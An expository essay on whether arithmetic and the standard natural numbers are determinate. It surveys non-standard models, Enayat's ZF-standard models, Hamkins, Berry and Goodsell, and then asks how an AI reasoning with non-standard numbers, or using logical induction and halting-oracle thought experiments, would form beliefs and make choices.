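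But how people use numbers might do more to settle which structure they intend than the sentences they would accept do. Horsten, for example, thinks that a method of adding helps to fix what number words refer to, and a program can carry out that method. Warren and Waxman set aside arguments of this kind, but they discuss the omega-rule, stronger forms of induction and Field's use of time, and doubt that any of them works.

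They also don't think it helps to define arithmetical truth as whatever follows from the best possible theory, which people may never find. Something has to make that theory the best. If people's own principles for choosing theories make it the best, those principles are part of their practice, and the same problem applies to them.

They also consider the idea that people grasp the numbers directly, in imagination. This idea conflicts with the fourth premise if imagination works like perception of an independent abstract object, and it seems to conflict with the fifth if the whole structure is somehow in people's heads.

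Van Atten (2015), in *Intuition, iteration, induction*, defends the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's version of this idea. Brouwer held that arithmetic grows out of the experience of time, in which one moment gives way to another but stays in memory. He regarded induction as something we do in constructing numbers, not as a separate axiom. Parsons starts from rows of strokes. We can imagine a row without imagining exactly how many strokes it has, just as we can imagine a crowd at a baseball game, and we can see that another stroke could be added. But Parsons doesn't think we can see induction to be true in the same way, because induction is about all predicates, not just rows of strokes.

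People may well learn from experience of this kind how to get from one number to the next. It is less clear how they learn from it that every number can be reached in finitely many such steps.

Asked whether their argument is sound, Warren and Waxman answer "Maybe". Even a complete reply to it might not single out the standard numbers, because the argument is about the truth values of sentences. Every arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in a non-standard model of true arithmetic as in the standard model.

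### Standard in one universe and not in another

People usually explain "the standard model" in terms of sets. In Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the most widely used first-order theory of sets, the set of natural numbers is called ω, and different models of ZF can have different sets as ω.

Suppose V is the universe of all sets and U is a model of ZF inside V. The set in U that fits ZF's definition of ω, with its arithmetic, is a model of PA. The logician Ali Enayat calls such a model ZF-standard, and his paper *Standard Models of Arithmetic* studies which models of PA are of this kind. A ZF-standard model may contain numbers that are non-standard in V. Michael Weiss and John Baez discuss Enayat's paper in a series of blog conversations, and they describe this picture of V, U and ω in *Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic 25* (2022).

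Mathematicians whose word "set" covered only the sets in U could prove that their numbers obey induction for every set, and that every model of PA begins with a copy of those numbers. So they would have the same reasons as anyone else for calling their numbers standard.

*Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 7* (2019) explains that this can't happen if U consists of real sets, uses the real membership relation and includes all the members of its sets, because its ω is then the same as V's. We can check that a set is ω by looking only inside it, whereas we would have to search the whole universe to check that we have all the subsets of ω. So U can have non-standard numbers only if its membership relation differs in an important way from the real one.

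Many non-standard models of PA are not ZF-standard, meaning that they are not the ω of any model of ZF. *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 12* (2019) notes that ZF proves that PA is consistent, because it proves that the axioms of PA are true of ω. "PA is consistent" is therefore true in every ZF-standard model, which excludes any model in which a program finds a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms.

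*Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 18* (2020) gives Enayat's exact test for countable non-standard models of PA. Such a model is ZF-standard if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement with ZF.** If a sentence is true in the model, then for each ordinary number n, nothing in the model codes a proof of the sentence's negation from the first n axioms of ZF.
- **Recursive saturation.** Suppose a program lists conditions on a number, which may mention finitely many particular elements of the model. If, for any finitely many of the conditions, some element meets them all, then a single element meets every condition on the list.

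A ZF-standard model with non-standard numbers is recursively saturated because of overspill. Since ω is a set in U, we can define truth in ω within U and apply U's induction to the property "some number meets the first n conditions". This property holds for every ordinary n, so it also holds for some non-standard n. A number that meets the first n conditions for such an n meets all the conditions on the original list.

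If ZF proves no false sentences of arithmetic, some non-standard models of true arithmetic pass Enayat's test. Two people could therefore agree about every sentence of arithmetic while one counts as standard some elements that the other counts as non-standard.

In *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 6*, Baez hopes to show that the standard model is less definite than people think, so that "what you think is the standard model, may be nonstandard for me." He wonders whether some very large numbers might be hard to classify as standard or non-standard, such as values of the busy beaver function. This function, Σ(n), is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can print before it stops. Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the usual axioms of set theory can't determine Σ(7918), if a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. But Baez admits that this is no evidence that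 Σ(7918) is non-standard.

### Hamkins's multiverse

Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can accept all of Enayat's results. On this view, V's ω is the real one, and the mathematicians in U are talking about something else.

In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), the set theorist Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that none of these universes is the real one. He also proposes that every universe has non-standard natural numbers when viewed from some other universe. If so, nobody's standard model is standard in an absolute sense.

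Gitman and Hamkins had already proved in 2010 that if set theory is consistent, there is a collection of models that satisfies all the principles Hamkins proposed for the multiverse. This shows that his picture is coherent if set theory is, but not that it is true. The proof takes place in ordinary set theory, where every model in the collection has non-standard numbers. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can therefore interpret the theorem as a fact about unusual structures inside that universe.

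### Can mathematicians simply choose?

If some questions in arithmetic have no definite answer, perhaps mathematicians can choose an answer and add it as an axiom. In *Σ⁰₁ Soundness isn't Enough*, Berry attributes a view of this kind to Clarke-Doane, who she says has since given it up. The view would help explain how mathematicians manage to be right about objects they can't observe. If many different axioms would have been true, it is less surprising that mathematicians picked true ones.

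On the view Berry attributes to Clarke-Doane, mathematicians may add only axioms that don't lead to a false sentence of the form "some number has this property", where we can check by calculation whether any given number has the property. Logicians call a theory that proves no such false sentences Σ⁰₁-sound. A more extreme view allows any consistent choice of axioms. Mathematicians could then add "PA is inconsistent" to PA and be speaking truly, although PA is in fact consistent.

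This excludes "PA is inconsistent", which states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. It also prevents mathematicians from choosing the answer to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, its negation is a false sentence of the forbidden form, and if it is false, a counterexample already refutes it. But the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13) has a more complicated form, and mathematicians could choose either answer if neither led to a false sentence of the forbidden form.

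Berry argues that we can't know we have this freedom, even about a single sentence. She imagines that Alice adds such a sentence to the axioms of arithmetic, Bob adds its negation, and both then speak truly. Her argument assumes that we can describe each person's meaning with a model in which words like "emperor" keep their ordinary sense.

1. Alice and Bob disagree about a sentence of arithmetic, so they can't both mean the standard numbers. Suppose Alice's numbers include non-standard ones.
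2. For all we know, the Roman Empire will return and last forever, with emperors in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, each finitely many places from the first.
3. As with the early coin flips, Alice's standard numbers would use up all the emperors, so induction would fail for "there is an nth emperor".
4. But Alice accepts induction for emperors as a basic truth about numbers, and we assumed that her basic truths remain true. So there can't be an endless line of emperors like this.

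Anyone who knew that Alice and Bob were both free to choose could therefore work out, without any evidence about Rome or the future, that the empire won't last forever in this way. Berry concludes that nobody knows they were both free to choose. Unlike her argument about coin flips, this one depends only on what we can't rule out in advance, not on what is physically possible.

The argument uses the notion of an endless sequence of the standard kind, so it might seem to assume that arithmetic is determinate. Berry replies that someone who doubts that it is can still follow the proof in ordinary set theory and reach the same unwelcome conclusion about emperors. Such a person could instead deny that a model can describe what Alice means, or accept the conclusion. Berry also acknowledges that her argument doesn't refute Putnam's sceptic, since we don't know that any physical things form an endless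 sequence of the standard kind. Her conclusion is about what we can know, and it leaves open whether arithmetic is determinate.

### Are the numbers themselves definite?

Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, distinguishes whether arithmetical sentences have definite meanings from whether the numbers have a definite arrangement. Even if "there are infinitely many twin primes" had exactly one meaning, there might be no fact about whether it was true.

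Goodsell argues that there always is such a fact. The argument uses a logic for "it is determinate that", which includes two principles about groups of things:

- If something is one of some things, it is determinately one of them.
- If each of some things is determinately a certain way, it is determinate that they are all that way.

Goodsell illustrates the first with the Miles Davis Quintet. At some point in 1955, it may have been unclear whether Sonny Rollins or John Coltrane was in the band, and so which five people made up the band. But it was always clear that Coltrane was one of these five people: Davis, Garland, Chambers, Jones and Coltrane.

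Likewise, a doubter can say that it is indeterminate which things are the natural numbers. Goodsell's proof is meant to show that this makes no difference to arithmetic:

1. By Dedekind's theorem, any two structures that satisfy the second-order axioms match.
2. Take the things that are in fact the numbers, in their usual order. If they are determinately distinct from one another, they determinately satisfy the axioms.
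3. Whether an arithmetical claim is true of these things is also determinate.
4. It is determinate that the natural numbers satisfy the axioms. So whatever the numbers are, they determinately match the things in step 2.
5. Matching structures agree about every arithmetical claim, so each claim is either determinately true or determinately false.

The second principle about groups resembles the omega-rule, since it lets us infer a determinate fact about all the numbers from a fact about each one. A doubter who equates "determinate" with "provable from our axioms" might reject it, because provability doesn't support this inference. PA proves of each number that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, but it can't prove that no number does. Goodsell answers that the principle concerns only the things that are in fact the numbers, so it allows that it may be indeterminate which things those are.

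The proof doesn't show that people's words refer to the standard numbers. We can interpret the whole proof in one of Henkin's models with non-standard numbers, where "any things" covers only the collections on the model's list and "it is determinate that" adds nothing to the sentence after it. Goodsell's principles and conclusion are then all true, although the numbers are non-standard. Goodsell recognises that what number words refer to is a separate question. One answer he finds promising, which goes back to David Lewis, is that some structures are more natural things to talk about than others. But if an abstract structure's naturalness helps to explain what people mean, Warren and Waxman could object that this conflicts with their fourth premise.

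### Dummett's point

In *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem* (1963), the philosopher Michael Dummett argued that the only way to give someone a model is to describe it. To describe a model of arithmetic, we already need the idea of a natural number or a stronger idea, such as the idea of a set. So we can't learn from non-standard models that "natural number" has no definite meaning, because we use that meaning to tell which models are non-standard.

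Dummett also applied this to people who think the standard model explains how we understand numbers. We can't explain what someone means by "natural number" by saying they have the standard model in mind, since we need the idea of a natural number to say which model that is. He thought the concept was still indefinite in another way, because we can't list once and for all the properties to which induction applies.

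Gaifman gives a similar reply to someone who asks what makes people mean the standard model. He says the intended model is the one the questioner has just called "standard". He contrasts non-standard models with non-Euclidean geometries. When mathematicians found structures that satisfied all of Euclid's axioms except the one about parallel lines, they accepted these as other kinds of space. But nobody takes a non-standard model to be another kind of natural number sequence.

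This works well against someone who uses non-standard models to raise the doubt, but less well against Hamkins, who can call another universe's numbers non-standard relative to his own without claiming that his own are absolute. Warren and Waxman's argument doesn't mention non-standard models, but it relies on notions like "program" and "consistent", so if arithmetic were indeterminate, parts of their argument might be too. That would be awkward for them, but it wouldn't explain what makes arithmetic determinate. Gaifman agrees that philosophers still need to explain how people have mathematical knowledge.

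### What a machine could aim to match

If people intend a single structure, a machine that matches them must intend only the standard natural numbers. Its builders can aim for this even if nobody has yet explained how people do it.

If the way people use number words leaves a range of structures acceptable, a machine that singled out one of them would be more definite than people are. The range might consist of the structures that count as standard in some model of ZF. If ZF is consistent, the range would then include structures in which "ZF is inconsistent" is true. The view that Berry attributes to Clarke-Doane excludes those structures, because it holds that whether a given program stops always has a definite answer. On that view, the goal of running only programs that stop is definite, but a goal that depended on whether there are infinitely many twin primes might not be.

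A third target is the set of sentences that are true in every acceptable structure, which is roughly how Warren and Waxman define determinate truth. If the acceptable structures are the ZF-standard ones, this set is just the arithmetical theorems of ZF, and a program can list them. On the view Berry attributes to Clarke-Doane, the set also includes every truth of the form "this program never stops", and no program can list all of those. If the acceptable structures were all models of true arithmetic, the target would be true arithmetic, but it would still be open which structure people meant.

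Builders can avoid choosing between these targets by relying on deference, because the machine's number words would then be as definite as people's, whichever view is right. If they want to write the target down as axioms instead, they have to choose, and the theorems of ZF are the only one of the three sets of sentences that they can give a machine in full.

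## What would an AI do differently if it had non-standard numbers in mind?

Suppose an AI system's number words fit a non-standard model. If the model is one of true arithmetic, the system can hold all the right beliefs about sums, primes and programs, and those beliefs won't lead it to do anything that looks odd. In other non-standard models, some sentences that are false of the standard numbers are true. A system whose beliefs fit one of those models accepts falsehoods, and the consequences depend on what kind of claim it gets wrong.

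### Claims about stopping

Logicians sort arithmetical claims by how "some number" and "every number" occur in them. The table assumes that PA is consistent and that we can check each case by calculation.

| Kind of claim | Example | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular calculation | "This program stops within 1,000 steps" | true in every model of PA | false in every model |
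| "Some number …" (Σ₁) | "This program stops" | true in every model | true in some models, unless PA refutes it |
| "Every number …" (Π₁) | "This program never stops" | false in some models, unless PA proves it | false in every model |
| "For every number, some number …" (Π₂) | "This program stops on every input" | false in some models, unless PA proves it | true in some models, unless PA refutes it |

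As the second row shows, a program that really stops does so in every model, so the models can differ only about programs that never stop.

A theorem of PA is true in every model of PA, including the standard one. So if engineers prove from PA that a program never opens a certain valve, they can let an AI use the result without knowing which model it has in mind.

### Waiting for a contradiction

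Suppose a system accepts PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which PA can't refute. If we show it a machine that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, the system predicts that the machine will stop.

After a day the machine is still running, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the system never said when the machine would stop. If we ask whether it will stop within a thousand steps, the system can follow it for that long and prove that it won't. The same is true for a million steps, or any other number we can write down. The system rejects every deadline we offer and still maintains that the machine will stop, and any finite set of these answers is consistent.

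Someone could make money from this by selling the system a ticket that pays $1,000 whenever the machine stops. The system should be willing to pay $999 for it, and the seller would never have to pay out. But if the system values money 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a $1,000 prize about 1,150 years away is worth less than a cent to it. If it has also worked out that the machine won't stop before then, it will pay almost nothing for the ticket, just like a system that thinks PA is consistent. The false belief therefore matters most for a system that doesn't mind how long it waits.

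Having non-standard numbers in mind could also affect how the system treats its own reasoning. Its axioms include those of PA, so a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in its own axioms. If it believed PA was inconsistent, and its builders had told it to act only on axioms it believes to be consistent, it couldn't act on its own axioms.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Many safety claims have the same form as "this machine never stops". "This program never deletes the backups" means that it doesn't delete them at step 1, or at step 2, and so on. If we run the program inside a monitor that stops at the first deletion, the claim becomes "this monitor never stops".

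As long as the system's whole theory is consistent, the false axiom can't lead it to conclude wrongly that the program will never delete the backups. If the program deleted them at step 400, PA would prove that it does, so a theory that also proved "never" would contradict itself. The system instead errs by predicting deletions that never happen. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and deletes the backups if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never deletes them, but the system concludes that it will.

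Promises that something will happen *eventually* are more dangerous. Suppose a program must return control to a human operator when it finishes its task, and the task is to find a contradiction in PA. The system can prove that the program will return control, although the program never will. Engineers could guard against this by requiring a deadline, such as a million steps, because checking whether control returns by then is a finite calculation that has the same result in all the models.

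### Confidence in "every number"

A system might not accept "PA is inconsistent" outright, but only give it some probability. In 1964, Haim Gaifman, whose defence of a single standard structure came up earlier, proposed a condition on such probabilities. The probability that every number has a property should equal the limit of the probabilities that the first few numbers all have it, as we include more and more of them:

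P(∀n φ(n)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(k)), as k grows without end.

If the system's probabilities are coherent, the left side can't be larger than the right, because "every number has the property" implies each of the finite conjunctions. But it can be smaller. The difference is the probability the system gives to 0, 1, 2 and so on all having the property while some other number, which would have to be non-standard, lacks it.

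For example, PA proves of each standard number that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. A coherent system that gives PA's theorems probability 1 therefore gives every finite conjunction of these statements probability 1. If it gives "PA is consistent" only 90 per cent, the other 10 per cent goes to the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and that number would have to be non-standard.

Gaifman's condition uses only instances that the language can name. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) makes this explicit in a version for a richer logic, where the finite conjunctions range over terms of the language. In arithmetic, these terms include the numerals, which name only standard numbers.

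*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that Gaifman's condition is very demanding. If probabilities give 1 to every theorem of PA, add up correctly for sentences PA proves incompatible, and satisfy Gaifman's condition, they must give 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every arithmetical falsehood.

1. If a program stops, PA proves it, so "it stops" has probability 1.
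2. If a program never stops, PA refutes "it stops at step 0", "it stops at step 1" and so on. Every finite conjunction of the denials has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, so does "it never stops".
3. If a program stops on every input, each "it stops on input n" has probability 1 by step 1, and Gaifman's condition gives "it stops on every input" probability 1. If the program fails on some input, step 2 gives that failure probability 1, so "it stops on every input" has probability 0.
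4. The same reasoning covers claims with more alternations of "every" and "some".

The condition does for probabilities what the omega-rule does for proofs, and like that rule it still leaves the non-standard models of true arithmetic.

No program can compute these probabilities, or even produce guesses that eventually settle on them. If one could, we could turn it into a formula of arithmetic that is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

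### What a program has to give up

Mercier and colleagues next drop Gaifman's condition and require only coherence. No program can compute even coherent probabilities, but a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on them. One method goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Every sentence ends up with probability 1 or 0, and averaging several theories built this way gives probabilities in between.

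The order of the list matters. PA doesn't refute "PA is inconsistent", so if that sentence comes before anything that rules it out, the method accepts it with certainty. We also can't tell when a guess has settled or how far it is from its final value, so Mercier and colleagues think such probabilities are no more useful to us than ones no formula can define.

A program could try to satisfy at least part of Gaifman's condition by becoming ever more confident of each true claim that a given program never stops. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that if such a program's probabilities also meet some plausible coherence requirements, then some short, true claims in the table's last row must end up with arbitrarily low probabilities. Their theorem appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

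A simple version of the argument shows why. Suppose the probabilities settle, and approach 1 for every true claim that a program never stops.

1. Take a program that runs forever on some input, say 12. The probability of "it never stops on input 12" approaches 1. This is incompatible with "it stops on every input", so the probability of that claim approaches 0.
2. Suppose that every *true* claim of the form "it stops on every input" ended up with a probability of at least 1 per cent. We could then find out which programs stop on every input by guessing "yes" whenever the current probability is above half a per cent. Each guess would eventually be right and stay right.
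3. But logicians have proved that no program can do this, even if it may revise each guess any finite number of times. So some true claims end up below 1 per cent, and the same argument works for any other percentage.

Suppose the system also learns to believe whatever PA proves. It then comes to believe that one of these neglected programs stops on input 0, on input 1, and so on, yet it nearly rules out that the program stops on every input. Its beliefs about single runs now allow for a non-standard input rather than non-standard steps.

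### A market in sentences

The other option is to let the system stay unsure about some programs that never stop. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this, called a logical inductor. It gives every sentence a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while another process slowly proves theorems.

We can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must not allow any trader to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, if a program can work out the trader's strategy in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from this requirement.

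The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute never settles at 0 or 1. Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, another for less than 12.5 cents, and so on, without running out of money. If PA is consistent, no theorem of PA will rule out that the shares pay out, so the trader's possible winnings would have no limit. The requirement forbids such unlimited winnings, so the price has to stay above some positive level.

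This argument gives the standard numbers no special treatment. Winnings count in any situation that the theorems proved so far allow, even one where only a non-standard number codes the contradiction. The logical inductor therefore never becomes certain that PA is consistent, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't show that it even ends up assigning this a high probability. They accept that it fails Gaifman's condition, because no program can satisfy the condition for "never" claims while approaching fully coherent beliefs.

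The logical inductor does much better when the question limits proof length or running time. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, we can ask it on day n whether PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. If PA is consistent, the probability it assigns to "no" approaches 1 as n grows. Similarly, for any program that never stops, the probability it assigns to the program stopping within f(n) steps approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues put such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that do stop after a very long time.

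Conditioning a logical inductor for PA on the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Its probability that the search for a contradiction will eventually succeed approaches 1. But the result about deadlines still applies, so its probability that the search will succeed by day n's deadline f(n) approaches 0, as it did for the original inductor. If two systems differ only in this belief, they should eventually agree about plans whose results matter only up to such a deadline.

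Garrabrant and colleagues warn, though, that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and that the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also only forms beliefs and doesn't choose actions.

### The aliens' black box

So far the system has been unsure about facts that no program can work out in general, but it might meet something that seems to report them correctly. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem. Each box takes one question an hour about whether some program stops, and nobody may open it. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, so many people want to buy one.

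In Dai's thought experiment, aliens offer to sell a box that they say solves the halting problem, and an AI that protects the Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. The AI uses a prior over programs, like Solomonoff's, which gives probability only to what some program could produce. It gives the aliens' claim zero probability and attributes the box's right answers to luck. Enough evidence would persuade people, so Dai thinks such a prior leaves out part of what we mean by learning from experience. Allowing more powerful computers in the prior would not fix this, because the AI would then rule out boxes that solve the halting problem for those computers. Dai had earlier suggested measuring simplicity by descriptions in set theory, but found that this gives zero probability to a device that can settle every question about sets.

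The scientists can check some of the box's answers by running the program. If the program stops, that confirms an answer of "stops" and refutes an answer of "never". But if the box wrongly answers that the search for a contradiction in PA will stop, no amount of waiting will expose the error. A box whose answers came from a non-standard model could make this mistake and still be right about every program that stops and every program that PA proves never stops. The scientists could ask whether the search stops by a given deadline, and the box would answer no each time. A genuine box would also answer no for every deadline before the program stopped, which could be very late.

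### Can a computable system act on what it can't compute?

In a discussion that Dai (2009) began with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Yudkowsky argued that Solomonoff's method doesn't have to assume that the universe is computable. It is meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner. If a scientist's reasoning is computable, the prior includes a program that makes the same predictions, even if the scientist is thinking about uncomputable things.

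Suppose a 1,000-bit program makes the scientist's predictions, and we score each predictor by multiplying the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Solomonoff's predictor then scores at least about 2^(−1,000) times as much as the scientist, however many predictions they make.

This is a good reply about predictions. The AI can't describe the box as a solution to the halting problem, but in the long run it can predict what people will see when they use the box about as well as the scientists who do describe it that way. This may not be enough for a customer who cares whether "never" is true, and not just whether anyone will see the program stop.

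Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't win the prediction game, but argued that choosing is different from predicting. His examples use the busy beaver function from the previous section, BB(n), which no program can compute for every n. Suppose you think there is a 1 in BB(100) chance that the next symbol is 0, and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101) dollars. The guess is worth BB(101)/BB(100) dollars on average, which is more than $1 because BB(101) is larger than BB(100). You can therefore prefer the guess to a guaranteed dollar without being able to work out either number.

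In the same way, a computable system can prove that one option is better than another even if it can't compute the value of either. This seems right, and it needs no uncomputable machinery, since a proof is a finite string. Sometimes there is no proof either way, and Dai said those cases would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have. Logical induction is a later attempt at such a theory.

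Dai also tried to construct a game in which Solomonoff's predictor does infinitely worse than a person. The symbols are BB(1) 1s, then a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on. Betting on 1 always pays 1/2¹⁰⁰, while betting on 0 pays 1 if a 0 comes up. After the first few runs, a person should always bet on 1, because the next 0 is extremely far off. Dai claims that the predictor will keep betting on 0 at places with a short description, such as twice the length of the last run. But he doesn't prove that it would do this forever, and after enough failures it might learn that those places always bring a 1.

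The false axiom could also change a choice when the system reasons about uncomputable quantities, without the system itself having to wait endlessly. One example involves a machine with *k* states that searches for a contradiction in PA and tallies its steps in 1s. If PA is consistent, the machine never stops, so it doesn't count towards BB(*k*), which is some ordinary number. A system that accepts "PA is inconsistent" concludes that the machine does stop, but for any number we name, it can prove that the machine doesn't stop within that many steps. So for any number we name, it concludes that BB(*k*) is larger.

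If this system is offered a choice between BB(*k*) dollars and a fixed sum, maximises money, and has time to work out the proof, it will always choose BB(*k*) dollars, even when the fixed sum is larger. A system that accepts only PA won't make this mistake, but it can't prove that any fixed sum is larger than BB(*k*), because its axioms leave open whether the machine stops. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" settles whether this machine stops, but may still leave the question open for other machines with *k* states.
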